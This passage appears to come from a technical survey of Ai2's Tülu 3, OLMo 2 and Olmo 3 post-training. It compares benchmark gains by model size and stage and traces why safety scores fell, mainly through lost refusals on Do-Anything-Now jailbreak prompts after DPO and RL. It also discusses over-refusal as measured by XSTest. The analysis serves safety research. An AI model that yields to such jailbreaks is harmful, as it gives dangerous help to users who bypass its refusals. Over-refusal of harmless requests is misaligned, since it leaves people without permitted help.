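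The final scores do not rise steadily with size either. The 70B model scored highest, at 88.3, and the 405B model scored about a point above the 8B. Meta's chat models scored 75.2, 76.5 and 86.8 at 8B, 70B and 405B. Tülu 3 therefore scored 10 to 12 points higher than Meta's models at the two smaller sizes and about the same at 405B.

The 405B model's safety score fell little after SFT, partly because it was already 6.7 points below the 70B model's. The reason for that gap is unclear. Ai2 apparently used the same SFT data at all three sizes but doubled the batch size at 405B, so the model got half as many updates at the same learning rate as the 70B model. Ai2 also trained the smaller SFT models with several random seeds and kept the best one at each size. At 70B, three seeds gave overall averages from 70.0 to 72.6. Ai2 was able to do little tuning of any kind at 405B, so the lower starting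 score may reflect a less well-tuned run.

### Which tests account for the loss

Lambert and colleagues give scores for each test at 8B and 70B. The table shows these scores after SFT, DPO and RLVR, with the total change in brackets.

| Test | 8B | 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench | 98.4 → 94.4 → 94.7 (−3.7) | 98.8 → 97.8 → 97.8 (−1.0) |
| WildGuardTest | 99.2 → 98.9 → 98.5 (−0.7) | 99.1 → 99.2 → 98.9 (−0.2) |
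| JailbreakTrigger | 95.8 → 87.0 → 85.5 (−10.3) | 95.3 → 87.0 → 86.7 (−8.6) |
| Do-Anything-Now | 88.3 → 69.7 → 62.0 (−26.3) | 93.7 → 69.0 → 67.7 (−26.0) |
| WildJailbreakTest | 86.7 → 81.1 → 78.8 (−7.9) | 88.6 → 86.3 → 86.2 (−2.4) |
| XSTest | 90.4 → 92.4 → 93.3 (+2.9) | 91.1 → 94.9 → 92.4 (+1.3) |

Both models continued to refuse nearly all direct requests. Most of the decline comes from Do-Anything-Now, which accounts for 57% of the net loss at 8B and 70% at 70B. The 8B model failed on 35 of the test's 300 prompts after SFT and on 114 at the end of training. The 70B model went from 19 failures to 97, a fivefold increase, so its score on this test fell by about as much as the 8B model's.

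The two models also had almost the same scores after DPO on the two worst tests. Both scored 87.0 on JailbreakTrigger, and they were within a point of each other on Do-Anything-Now, where the 70B model had been 5 points ahead before DPO. Their preference mixes shared most of their prompts, so the data may largely determine a model's scores after DPO. The Tülu 2 models similarly ended up with answers of about the same length.

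The average safety score fell less at 70B than at 8B mainly because of WildJailbreakTest, where the 8B model lost 5.5 points more, and HarmBench. Most of the 8B model's decline on HarmBench came from requests for misinformation. Its refusal rate for these fell from 100% to 79.6%, which accounts for about 11 of the net loss of 12 refusals. Its refusal rate for requests about chemical and biological weapons or drugs fell only from 100% to 97.6%. On WildGuardTest, the 8B model still refused at least 95% of prompts in every risk category.

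The scores that held up best may be on the tests closest to the training data. WildGuardTest comes from the same source as WildGuardMix, which supplied 50,000 SFT prompts. The original training collections also contained Do-Anything-Now prompts, and 54% of that test overlapped with WildChat, but Ai2 removed the matching prompts before training. Closeness to the training data can't be the whole explanation, since WildJailbreakTest also has a training counterpart and its scores fell.

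Lambert and colleagues don't publish a breakdown by test for the 405B model, so its small loss is hard to interpret. Its 6.7-point deficit after SFT could come from scoring a few points lower on every test or 40 points lower on one. If the model was already weak on Do-Anything-Now by then, DPO would have had few refusals left to remove there. Ai2 released the checkpoints, so running the six tests on them would provide the missing breakdown.

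### Preference ratings that left out harmlessness

Safety scores plausibly fell after DPO because of how GPT-4o rated the answers. It scored helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not harmlessness. The guidelines that Lambert and colleagues gave it put refusals at a disadvantage. Under them, a response that declines to answer gets 3 out of 5 for honesty, and one that does not address the task gets 1 for instruction-following. Suppose a refusal gets 1 for instruction-following, 2 for helpfulness, 3 for honesty and 5 for truthfulness. Its mean is 2.75, so a competent answer to the harmful request that gets 4 on every scale would be preferred.

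GPT-4o may not follow the guidelines this literally. OpenAI trained it to avoid harm, so it may mark down harmful answers even when no criterion mentions harm. But changing the judge made little difference to safety in a development experiment. The team had five models rate the same answers to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the DPO models trained on those ratings had safety averages between 61.6 and 62.8. The team did not test adding a harmlessness criterion.

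A lack of safety prompts is a less likely cause. Lambert and colleagues list 425,145 prompts for DPO, of which 63,695 (15%) are safety and noncompliance prompts, a larger share than in SFT. The 8B and 70B mixes are both smaller than the full list, so the exact share at each size is uncertain. A safety prompt also helps preserve refusals only if the refusal is the preferred answer in its pair.

DPO can preserve refusals when the pairs do favor them. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes a Hausa model trained on pairs in which refusal was preferred to compliance. After DPO, the model still refused every harmful test prompt, and it wrongly refused 11% of harmless ones, fewer than after SFT. Another way to avoid the problem is to judge safety separately. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese model whose developers did this for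 safety prompts and used a helpfulness judge for most of the rest.

Later work by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, also suggests that preference data can weaken safety. Goodfire ran DPO on Llama 3 70B with Tülu 3 data and on other models with Ai2's newer preference data. General performance rose, but the models became less robust to certain harmful requests. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, OLMo 2 7B learned during DPO to comply with some requests it had previously refused. The researchers used the model's internal activity to find the preference pairs responsible, and retraining without them significantly reduced the behavior. Ai2 says such tracing is possible because it publishes every preferred and rejected answer.

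Harmful pairs can be a small minority of a preference dataset. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) rated 95% to 98% of the content in several open preference datasets as safe. In a mix the size of Tülu 3 8B's, the remaining 2% to 5% would be roughly 5,000 to 14,000 pairs.

### Refusals lost as a side effect

The preference data may not be the only cause, because further training can weaken refusals even when it is unrelated to safety. Lu and colleagues showed this with copies of a 1B OLMo 2 model that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. All copies went through the same Tülu-style SFT, including its safety examples, and afterwards refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO on UltraFeedback then cut the refusal rate by 32.2 points in the copy whose pretraining ended with ordinary web text, and by 24.0 points in the copy whose pretraining ended with text about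 harmful scenarios and how to handle them. A model's refusal rate after SFT therefore doesn't predict how much DPO will lower it.

The same study tested learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁷, and both copies lost fewer refusals at the lower rate. Ai2 used the higher rate for its 8B model and the lower one for the 70B and 405B models, so the larger models might have lost less for that reason alone. The 405B run also used larger batches and probably made fewer updates than the 70B run. These settings could explain much of the smaller loss at 405B. They don't explain the results on Do-Anything-Now, where the 70B model lost about 6 points more during DPO than the 8B model, despite its lower rate.

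The RLVR tasks differed between the model sizes, which is the obvious candidate for explaining the different safety results. The 8B and 70B models trained partly on prompts with checkable conditions, which might teach a model to comply more readily in general, and their safety averages fell. The 405B model trained only on MATH, and its safety average rose slightly. These results are consistent with that explanation, but the changes are small. At 8B, nearly three quarters of the net loss from RLVR comes from 23 additional failures on Do-Anything-Now. At 70B, more than half of the net loss comes from XSTest.

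Training only on math can also reduce refusals. Lu and colleagues used GRPO to teach their 1B models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 59% in both copies, while refusals fell by 16.9 points in the copy that had last seen web text and by 6.1 in the other. The amount a model changes during training probably matters too. Lambert and colleagues report that the 70B model's KL divergence stayed well below 1 throughout RLVR, so it remained close to its DPO checkpoint, and its safety average barely changed.

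### What the average leaves out

XSTest improved at both sizes while the average fell. This can happen because more than half of its prompts are harmless, so a model that refuses less often can gain more on the harmless prompts than it loses on the harmful ones. The 8B model went from about 407 correct responses out of 450 to 420. It might have answered 13 more harmless prompts and refused as many harmful ones as before, or answered 25 more harmless prompts and refused 12 fewer harmful ones. Both would give the same score, but the second would make the model less safe. Separate scores for harmful and harmless prompts would distinguish the two cases. WildJailbreakTest's combined score has the same problem.

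The average also gives refusing much more weight than answering. A model that refused every prompt would score 100 on four of the tests and 44.4 on XSTest. On WildJailbreakTest it would score 90.5 if every prompt counts equally, or 50 if the harmful and harmless sets count equally. Its average across the six tests would then be 89.2 or 82.4. The first is higher than the averages of all three finished Tülu 3 models, and the second is about 3 points below the 8B's. Part of the 93.1 and 94.4 after SFT could therefore come from refusing too readily, which is consistent with the lower XSTest scores at that stage.

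A refusal rate is also an imperfect measure of harm. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, the copy that kept more of its refusals also refused more harmless requests, and the copies' outputs differed at most weakly in harmfulness, as scored by a classifier. The rate doesn't measure the quality of refusals either. The Hausa model refused every harmful prompt after DPO, but 94% to 95% of its refusals were rated low in quality, compared with roughly half to two thirds after SFT alone.

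DPO may have made Tülu 3 more reluctant to answer questions on subjects that the six tests don't cover. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) examined how the 8B DPO checkpoint handles culturally sensitive questions and concluded that DPO suppresses answers the model has encoded internally. Removing one direction from the model's activations at one layer eliminated all refusals on 20 questions, but removing random directions at that layer eliminated 88% of them, so the experiment is only modest evidence for a specific mechanism. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a study of a later Ai2 model, treats the general tendency to refuse as a confounder when measuring a model's values, because a change in that tendency can look like a change in values.

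These weaknesses also affect comparisons between developers. Ai2 wrote that Tülu 3 405B had a consistent edge over DeepSeek V3, "especially with the inclusion of safety benchmarks". Without safety, Tülu 3 405B averages 80.0 and DeepSeek V3 averages 79.0. With safety included, Lambert and colleagues give averages of 80.7 and 75.9, but DeepSeek V3's ten listed scores average 78.3. The corrected lead is 2.4 points, more than half of which comes from the six-task safety average.

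## OLMo 2, 2024 to 2025: the Tülu 3 recipe at 1B, 7B, 13B and 32B

OLMo 2's post-training follows Tülu 3 closely, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) lists scores after each stage at all four sizes. DPO helped the larger models more, while the gains from RLVR show no such pattern. OLMo 2's pretraining data are public, and Ai2 also provides pretraining checkpoints at least every 1,000 steps for every size. Meta has not published the data behind its Llama models, so outsiders can't tell how much math or instruction data a Tülu model built on Llama had seen before Ai2 began training it.

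### How pretraining differed by size

After the main phase of pretraining, which used mostly web text, Ai2 ran a shorter phase called mid-training on higher-quality text and a large amount of math. For the three larger models, it repeated mid-training with the data in different orders or amounts, then averaged the weights of the resulting checkpoints.

| | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
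| Total tokens | about 4 trillion | 4.05 trillion | 5.6 trillion | 6.6 trillion |
| Mid-training runs | one of 50 billion tokens | three of 50 billion | three of 100 billion, one of 300 billion | same as 13B |
| Checkpoints averaged | none | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Training compute (10²³ operations) | 0.35 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 13.0 |

The larger models were trained on more tokens in total but fewer per parameter, about 210 at 32B compared with 580 at 7B. Averaging checkpoints probably gave the three larger models a small advantage over the 1B. When Walsh and colleagues tested this on six data mixes at 7B, the average of three checkpoints usually matched or beat the best single checkpoint.

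The public data also show that these models had already trained on RLVR's GSM8K problems during mid-training. The mid-training data include the GSM8K training set with solutions, along with synthetic problems modeled on it. The 50-billion-token sample contains this math data once, the 100-billion sample twice and the 300-billion sample four times, so the 13B and 32B models trained on it more times than the 7B did.

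Mid-training improved the smaller base models' benchmark results more, by 37.0% at 1B, 18.7% at 7B, 15.9% at 13B and 12.3% at 32B. These are relative improvements, which look larger when the starting score is low, but they suggest that the smallest model benefited most from data similar to the tests.

### Scores after each stage

Walsh and colleagues used the Tülu 3 evaluation without its coding tests. Each cell gives the scores after SFT, DPO and RLVR, and the overall average covers ten benchmarks.

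| Benchmark | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall average | 36.9 → 40.6 → 42.7 | 51.4 → 55.9 → 56.5 | 56.6 → 62.0 → 63.4 | 61.7 → 68.8 → 68.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 2.4 → 9.5 → 9.1 | 10.2 → 27.9 → 29.1 | 11.5 → 38.3 → 39.5 | 16.9 → 44.1 → 42.8 |
| MATH | 13.2 → 14.1 → 20.7 | 25.3 → 30.3 → 32.5 | 29.5 → 35.2 → 39.2 | 35.9 → 46.8 → 49.7 |
| GSM8K | 52.1 → 59.0 → 68.3 | 74.6 → 82.6 → 85.1 | 76.3 → 82.3 → 87.4 | 78.4 → 85.7 → 87.6 |
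| IFEval | 50.5 → 67.1 → 70.1 | 66.9 → 73.0 → 72.3 | 68.6 → 80.2 → 82.6 | 72.4 → 83.8 → 85.6 |
| Six-task safety average | 93.2 → 89.9 → 87.6 | 94.6 → 93.7 → 93.3 | 94.3 → 90.3 → 89.7 | 93.8 → 91.9 → 85.9 |

Some of Ai2's model cards list other scores for the 7B and 13B models, partly because Ai2 trained them twice. Ai2's *OLMo-2-1124-13B-Instruct* (2024) explains that the original chat models split text into tokens differently from their base models, so Ai2 retrained them and kept the old ones as previews. The final scores for these two sizes in Ai2's *OLMo 2 0325 32B Instruct* probably belong to the previews. If so, they give a rough idea of how much scores vary when Ai2 repeats all of post-training. From the preview to the retrained model, IFEval fell 3.3 points at 7B and rose 2.2 at 13B, while MATH changed by at most 1.2 points.

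### DPO gains

| DPO gain | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall average | +3.7 | +4.5 | +5.4 | +7.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | +7.1 | +17.7 | +26.8 | +27.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2, change in log-odds | 1.45 | 1.23 | 1.56 | 1.36 |
| MATH | +0.9 | +5.0 | +5.7 | +10.9 |
| MATH, change in log-odds | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| GSM8K | +6.9 | +8.0 | +6.0 | +7.3 |
| IFEval | +16.6 | +6.1 | +11.6 | +11.4 |
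| Safety | −3.3 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −1.9 |

The average gain from DPO rises at every step up in size, whereas it fell with size in both Tülu families. Much of the rise comes from AlpacaEval 2, where it is mostly an effect of measuring gains in percentage points. The 1B model won only 2.4% of its comparisons before DPO, so quadrupling its odds added just 7 points. In log-odds, the AlpacaEval 2 gain has no trend with size, and the largest difference between two sizes is less than two standard errors. Without AlpacaEval 2, the average gains are similar for the 1B, 7B and 13B models, at 3.3, 3.0 and 3.0 points, and larger for the 32B, at 4.8.

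The MATH gains are better evidence for a size effect because they increase with model size in both points and log-odds. The 32B model gained 5.2 points more than the 13B, a difference of nearly four standard errors, and the 7B gained 4.1 points more than the 1B, which is also well beyond chance. The 7B and 13B gains are statistically indistinguishable. In Tülu 3, by contrast, DPO raised MATH scores less at 70B than at 8B and lowered them at 405B.

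The learning rate is one possible explanation. Ai2 lowered it for the larger Tülu 3 models, but in OLMo 2 the 32B model had the highest of the three DPO rates that Walsh and colleagues give: 1 × 10⁻⁶ at 7B, 8 × 10⁻⁷ at 13B and 2 × 10⁻⁶ at 32B. In each family, the models with higher rates tended to gain more. Walsh and colleagues found that OLMo 2 needed much higher rates than the Llama-based models.

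Ai2 searched for a good learning rate at each of these sizes, so the different rates don't make the 32B result an artifact. Giving each model its own best rate is arguably fairer than giving them all the same one. But the searches weren't equally thorough. At 7B, the best rate was the highest one Ai2 tried, so a higher one might have done better. At 32B, Ai2 tried rates up to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ and found the best one inside the range.

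The SFT data also differed, with 939,104 prompts for the 7B and 13B models and a revised set of 866,138 for the 1B and 32B. For the revised set, Ai2 removed examples that mentioned a knowledge cutoff date, because these had led models to invent such dates. It also had a model solve each synthetic math problem five times and kept only those where a majority of the answers agreed. Cleaner math data can't by itself explain the 32B model's large DPO gain on MATH, because the 1B model trained on the same set and gained less than a point from DPO.

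Ai2 built the preference mixes with the Tülu 3 method but drew answers only from models whose licenses permit this use. The 7B mix had about 367,000 prompts and the 13B mix about 378,000, and each included answers from a development version of the SFT model of that size. The 13B mix apparently had 10,794 additional WildChat prompts with conditions to follow, which may have contributed to the 13B model's larger gain on IFEval. Apart from GPT-4o, every outside model in the listed pool had 34 billion parameters or fewer. The 32B model could therefore learn from models of about its own size and from the much stronger GPT-4o, whereas the 405B Tülu model was several times larger than the open models whose answers were used in the Tülu 3 data.

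*Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, part of the documentation for Ai2's training code, reports that DPO reruns at 7B and 13B performed about the same as the released models, with slight differences that may come from the random seed. Walsh and colleagues don't report answer lengths before and after DPO, so it is unknown whether answer lengths converged across the four sizes as they did in Tülu 2.

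### How Ai2 ran RLVR at each size

Ai2 used PPO for the 7B and 13B models in late 2024 and had switched to GRPO by the time it trained the 32B and 1B models in 2025. The number of training rounds also varied:

| | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm | GRPO | PPO | PPO | GRPO |
| Rounds | at least 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prompts | not stated by round | GSM8K, MATH, checkable conditions | same mix, then GSM8K alone, then MATH alone | same mix as 7B |
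| Learning rate | not stated | 4 × 10⁻⁷, falling | 3 × 10⁻⁷, falling | 5 × 10⁻⁷, constant |
| KL weight β | not stated | 0.05 or 0.07 | 0.1, then 0.03, then 0.1 | 0.1 (paper) or 0.01 (command) |
| Answers per batch | not stated | 224 | 248 | 1,792 |
| Answers written | not stated | up to 100,000 | up to 200,000 per round | 573,440 |

The paper by Walsh and colleagues gives two different values at 7B, one in its text and one in its settings table. At 32B, 0.01 is more likely, because it comes from a command that Ai2 copied directly from the training job.

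Ai2 had not planned three rounds for the 13B model. After the first, the model scored lower on GSM8K and MATH than an earlier development model, so the team trained it again on GSM8K alone and then on MATH alone. The last round raised both scores, although it contained no GSM8K problems. The 1B model also had extra training, since Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B Instruct* lists an earlier RLVR model, rather than the DPO checkpoint, as the starting point.

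The 7B and 13B runs each started their value model from a reward model of the run's own size, whereas the Tülu 3 runs probably all used an 8B one. This makes the 7B and 13B runs easier to compare.

### RLVR gains

| RLVR gain | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall average | +2.1 | +0.6 | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | −0.4 | +1.2 | +1.2 | −1.3 |
| MATH | +6.6 | +2.2 | +4.0 | +2.9 |
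| MATH, share of errors removed | 8% | 3% | 6% | 5% |
| MATH, change in log-odds | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| GSM8K | +9.3 | +2.5 | +5.1 | +1.9 |
| GSM8K, change in log-odds | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| IFEval | +3.0 | −0.7 | +2.4 | +1.8 |
| Safety | −2.3 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −6.0 |

The RLVR gain does not rise or fall steadily with size on any benchmark in the table. On MATH, where Ai2 had reported a larger gain for its 405B model, the OLMo 2 1B model gained the most on all three measures. It gained 3.7 points more than the 32B model, a difference of about three standard errors. The 13B model gained 1.1 points more than the 32B, which could easily be chance. The IFEval gains are all too small to separate from noise.

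The number of rounds predicts the gains better than model size does. The 1B and 13B models had more than one round and gained the most on MATH and GSM8K, while the 7B and 32B models had one round each and gained the least. When two models were trained with the same algorithm, the one with more rounds gained more, whether it was the larger model (13B over 7B with PPO) or the smaller (1B over 32B with GRPO).

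Extra rounds seem to have raised GSM8K scores more than MATH scores. In Walsh and colleagues' curves for the 13B model, GSM8K was at roughly 84% to 85% in the first round and finished at 87.4%. MATH was already at about 38% to 39.5% during the second round, so most of its 4-point gain probably came in the first. A single round may therefore have added roughly 2 to 4 points on MATH at each of 7B, 13B and 32B.

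The 1B model also had more left to learn. Before post-training, it solved 43.8% of GSM8K problems, compared with 63.2% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 1.5B. After post-training, it scored 68.3% and Qwen's chat model scored 66.2%. Walsh and colleagues suggest that very small models may need task-specific data, such as SFT data, during pretraining to do well on harder tests. If so, post-training may have taught the 1B model skills that the larger models had already learned.

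How much a model gained from DPO may also affect how much it gains from RLVR. Across the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 families, the largest model (405B) and the smallest (1B) had the two largest RLVR gains on MATH, and they had also gained the least on MATH from DPO. Some of this pattern is expected from chance, because a post-DPO score that happens to be low makes the DPO gain look smaller and the RLVR gain larger. But chance variation is too small to produce differences of 5 or 6 points. The 32B OLMo 2 model fits the pattern less well, since it gained 10.9 points from DPO and another 2.9 from RLVR.

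DPO did not lower the MATH score at any OLMo 2 size, so at 1B, unlike at 405B, RLVR was not recovering lost points. Together, DPO and RLVR raised MATH scores by 7.5 points at 1B, 7.2 at 7B, 9.7 at 13B and 13.8 at 32B. The 32B model gained the most, but nearly four fifths of its gain came from DPO.

### The change from PPO to GRPO

Ai2's reruns suggest that the RL algorithm can matter as much as the differences between sizes. According to Ai2's *Grouped Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, a new GRPO run at 7B outperformed the released PPO model. Ai2 attributes this mostly to PPO's value model, which started from a general reward model rather than one trained to predict whether an answer is correct.

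So the 2.2-point MATH gain at 7B understates what RLVR can do at that size, and the same may be true at 13B. The difference between the 13B and 32B gains combines at least three effects:

$$g(32\text{B}) - g(13\text{B}) = \text{size} + \text{algorithm and settings} + \text{rounds} = -1.1$$

Only the sum of these effects is known. The effect of size alone would be lower than −1.1 if GRPO helped the 32B model, and higher if the two extra rounds helped the 13B model. It also isn't safe to estimate the algorithm's effect from another model and subtract it. Replacing PPO with a better-tuned GRPO run added 4.1 points to the 8B Tülu model's MATH gain. Subtracting 4.1 from the 32B model's gain would imply that PPO would have lowered its score by 1.2 points, which is hard to believe. The benefit of switching probably depends on the model and on how well the PPO run was tuned.

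A fair test would run the 32B model's GRPO command on the 7B and 13B DPO checkpoints, with a learning-rate search at each size. Ai2 has released everything needed for this test. The 7B rerun is a start, but its documentation compares it with the old 7B model, not the 32B model.

### Results on unseen tests

Walsh and colleagues also ran the three larger models on five tests that Ai2 did not use during development. IFEval-OOD checks whether a model follows types of conditions that IFEval does not include. DeepMind Math consists of generated math exercises, and the other three tests cover admission exams, graduate-level science and general knowledge.

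| Scores after SFT, DPO and RLVR | 7B | 13B | 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of five tests | 29.8 → 31.8 → 32.2 | 33.0 → 35.5 → 35.2 | 39.3 → 43.8 → 44.9 |
| IFEval-OOD | 16.2 → 17.3 → 18.7 | 16.6 → 18.0 → 18.7 | 20.4 → 26.8 → 33.1 |
| DeepMind Math | 19.0 → 17.7 → 19.1 | 27.1 → 25.4 → 26.8 | 33.4 → 34.5 → 34.7 |

The gain from DPO again rises with size, from 2.0 points at 7B to 2.5 at 13B and 4.5 at 32B. The pattern on the development benchmarks is therefore less likely to have come from tuning the larger model to those tests.

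IFEval-OOD is the only test here on which RLVR clearly helped the largest model more than the smaller ones. The 32B model gained 6.3 points, compared with 1.4 at 7B and 0.7 at 13B. The 32B model's other four scores barely changed on average. All three models had trained on prompts with checkable conditions, and the 32B model may have learned a more general skill from them. Its larger gain could also come from differences in training, since it generated several times as many answers as the 7B and used GRPO. On DeepMind Math, RLVR helped the smaller models more, adding 1.4 points at both 7B and 13B but 0.2 at 32B.

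### Training curves and answer length

Walsh and colleagues plot the reward, KL divergence and average answer length during RLVR for the 7B and 13B models. The reward rose in every round. The KL divergence depended on the strength of the penalty, β. It reached about 8 in the 13B model's GSM8K round, where β was 0.03, but only about 3 or 4 in the rounds before and after, where β was 0.1.

Answer length changed little, staying between about 280 and 360 tokens in the 7B run and between 270 and 310 in the first 13B round, so the larger model did not write longer solutions to the same mix of prompts. Length varied much more with the kind of prompt. The 13B model's answers averaged about 90 tokens in the GSM8K round and 440 to 520 in the MATH round. These figures cover only training prompts, so they don't show whether RLVR changed the length of ordinary chat responses.

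### Safety

The largest OLMo 2 model lost the most on safety, whereas the largest Tülu 3 model lost the least. From SFT to the end of RLVR, the six-task safety average fell by 5.6 points at 1B, 1.3 at 7B, 4.6 at 13B and 7.9 at 32B. The four models started within 1.4 points of each other, so their starting levels can't explain why some lost more than others, though the starting level might explain the result for Tülu 3 405B.

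At 32B, three quarters of the loss came from RLVR, which raised the average failure rate from 8.1% to 14.1%. This is why RLVR added nothing to the model's overall average, even though the other nine benchmarks gained 0.7 points on average, the same as at 7B.

Safety scores fell more during RLVR for both GRPO models (2.3 and 6.0 points) than for either PPO model (0.4 and 0.6). The 32B run also had a constant learning rate and probably a much weaker KL penalty, so it could drift further from the DPO checkpoint. Such drift could reduce refusals, as math training did in the experiments by Lu and colleagues, even though none of the training tasks concerned safety. This explanation is plausible but unproven, with only two runs per algorithm. It fits the four results better than size does, since the 1B model lost more than the 7B and 13B.

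The finished 32B model has the lowest safety score of the four sizes in results corrected for a bug in Ai2's evaluation tools. The model cards could mislead readers on this, because the 32B card gives that model 85.9, above the 81.2 and 77.5 listed for the 7B and 13B. Those two lower figures appear to predate the correction. Ai2 said in its March 2025 announcement that the bug had lowered the original safety scores at both sizes. The correction raised the scores of the released 7B and 13B checkpoints by 11 to 13 points but changed the drop between training stages much less. The 7B model's total drop went from 1.5 points to 1.3, and the 13B model's from 3.2 to 4.6.

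Comparing safety levels between families is riskier. Walsh and colleagues list Tülu 3 8B at 75.4, about 10 points below the score Lambert and colleagues give for the same model. The bug changed scores by a similar amount, so the Walsh table may mix corrected and uncorrected scores.

Ai2 released a checkpoint for every 20 steps of RLVR at 1B and 32B. Ai2's *OLMo-2-1124-13B-Instruct-RLVR2* (2024) is the 13B model after its second round of RLVR. Ai2 chose step 320 as the final 32B model. Running the six safety tests on the 15 earlier checkpoints would show whether refusals declined gradually or mostly late in the run, and whether an earlier checkpoint had most of the math gain with less of the safety loss.

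## Olmo 3 and 3.1, from 2025: reasoning and chat models at 7B and 32B

Ai2 trained Olmo 3 Instruct and Think models at both 7B and 32B, so there are two comparisons between the sizes. Among the Instruct models, the 32B gained more on average from both DPO and RLVR. Among the Think models, DPO helped both sizes about equally. Which Think model gained more from RLVR depends on whether the 7B is compared with the 32B from November 2025 or with the version Ai2 released three weeks later, after more training.

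### Think and Instruct models

The Think models' responses, including the reasoning, averaged more than 10,000 tokens during reinforcement learning, with a limit of about 32,000. The evaluation removes the reasoning and scores only the final answer. The Instruct models answer directly, which suits ordinary chat and tasks where the model calls tools such as a search engine. Ettinger and colleagues see the two kinds as points on a spectrum of how many tokens a model uses per task.

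The Think models' SFT data contain about 2.3 million examples that include reasoning, much of it written by Alibaba's QwQ-32B and by DeepSeek-R1. For the Instruct line, Ettinger and colleagues further trained the Think model's SFT checkpoint on examples without the reasoning. At 7B, starting from this checkpoint raised the average score by 3.3 points and hardly affected the length of the answers. The Instruct models were therefore trained on long reasoning before they were trained on brief answers, which may explain some of their later gains.

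### Strong answers paired with weak ones

The Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 preference data came from a varied pool of models. Few open models that write out their reasoning were available to form such a pool for the Think preference data, so Ai2 used the method from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. For each of 200,000 prompts, Qwen 3 32B wrote the preferred answer and the much weaker Qwen 3 0.6B wrote the rejected one, and no judge was used.

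Ettinger and colleagues tested the pairs on a 7B development model:

| Model | Average of ten benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 32B (wrote the preferred answers) | 83.2 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B (wrote the rejected answers) | 35.1 |
| 7B model after SFT | 70.3 |
| The same model after more SFT on the preferred answers | 64.5 |
| The same model after DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

Training the 7B model to imitate the preferred answers lowered its score by 5.8 points, even though the model that wrote them scored 13 points higher than the 7B model. The team suspects that these answers were worse than the examples the 7B model had already learned from. This is plausible because Ai2 had checked many of the earlier examples for correctness but screened the preferred answers only for unsuitable topics and mentions of other models. DPO on the same answers raised the score by 2.6 points. It also raised the chance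 that at least one of 32 attempts at an AIME problem was correct, so it did more than make the model reliable on problems it could usually solve.

For the Instruct models, Ai2 combined pairs of this kind, written without reasoning, with pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged. The team compared the sources on another 7B development model:

| Preference data | Average of nine benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 |
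| OLMo 2 preference data | 55.5 |
| Judged pairs from newer models | 55.4 |
| The same, always including answers from weak models | 56.3 |
| The same, also rejecting the lowest-rated answer | 57.4 |
| Qwen 3 32B against Qwen 3 0.6B | 57.6 |
| Both kinds combined | 60.4 |

Newer models and a better judge brought no improvement by themselves. Ettinger and colleagues think the answers had all become good, leaving too little difference within each pair. Making the rejected answers worse then added 2 points. Tülu 3 chose its rejected answers at random from the lower-rated ones, so it may have missed part of the possible benefit. The advantage of combining both kinds of pair comes mostly from one benchmark, BBH, which accounts for more than two thirds of the 2.8-point average lead over the Qwen pairs alone. Without BBH, the lead is 1 point.

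### Scores after each stage

Each cell gives the scores after SFT, DPO and RLVR. In the Think 32B column, the last score in each cell is for the November model, Olmo 3. The average weights 17 benchmarks equally, including four not shown (AGI Eval, HumanEval+, MBPP+ and GPQA).

| Benchmark | Think 7B | Think 32B | Instruct 7B | Instruct 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of 17 | 62.2 → 64.3 → 67.1 | 69.7 → 71.7 → 73.4 | 41.3 → 48.7 → 52.8 | 50.3 → 60.6 → 66.2 |
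| MATH | 94.4 → 92.4 → 95.1 | 95.6 → 95.9 → 96.1 | 65.1 → 79.6 → 87.3 | 74.4 → 86.6 → 93.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 → 74.6 → 71.6 | 73.5 → 76.0 → 76.8 | 6.7 → 23.5 → 44.3 | 12.7 → 35.2 → 67.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 → 62.7 → 64.6 | 66.2 → 70.7 → 72.5 | 7.2 → 20.4 → 32.5 | 8.2 → 23.3 → 57.9 |
| OMEGA (math) | 37.8 → 40.5 → 45.0 | 43.1 → 45.2 → 50.6 | 14.4 → 22.8 → 28.9 | 15.5 → 33.3 → 42.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 → 60.6 → 66.5 | 70.5 → 74.5 → 76.0 | 18.0 → 28.4 → 32.9 | 30.6 → 51.1 → 61.7 |
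| BBH | 84.1 → 83.7 → 86.6 | 88.8 → 89.1 → 89.8 | 51.0 → 69.3 → 71.2 | 69.0 → 82.1 → 84.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 → 75.1 → 75.2 | 75.8 → 81.9 → 83.5 | 20.0 → 18.8 → 29.5 | 35.4 → 49.6 → 54.7 |
| IFEval | 77.9 → 75.9 → 88.2 | 83.9 → 80.6 → 89.0 | 81.7 → 82.0 → 85.6 | 87.7 → 87.3 → 88.8 |
| IFBench (unfamiliar conditions) | 30.0 → 28.3 → 41.6 | 37.0 → 34.4 → 47.6 | 27.4 → 29.3 → 32.3 | 29.7 → 36.3 → 39.7 |
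| MMLU | 74.9 → 74.8 → 77.8 | 85.3 → 85.2 → 85.4 | 67.1 → 69.1 → 69.1 | 79.0 → 81.9 → 80.9 |
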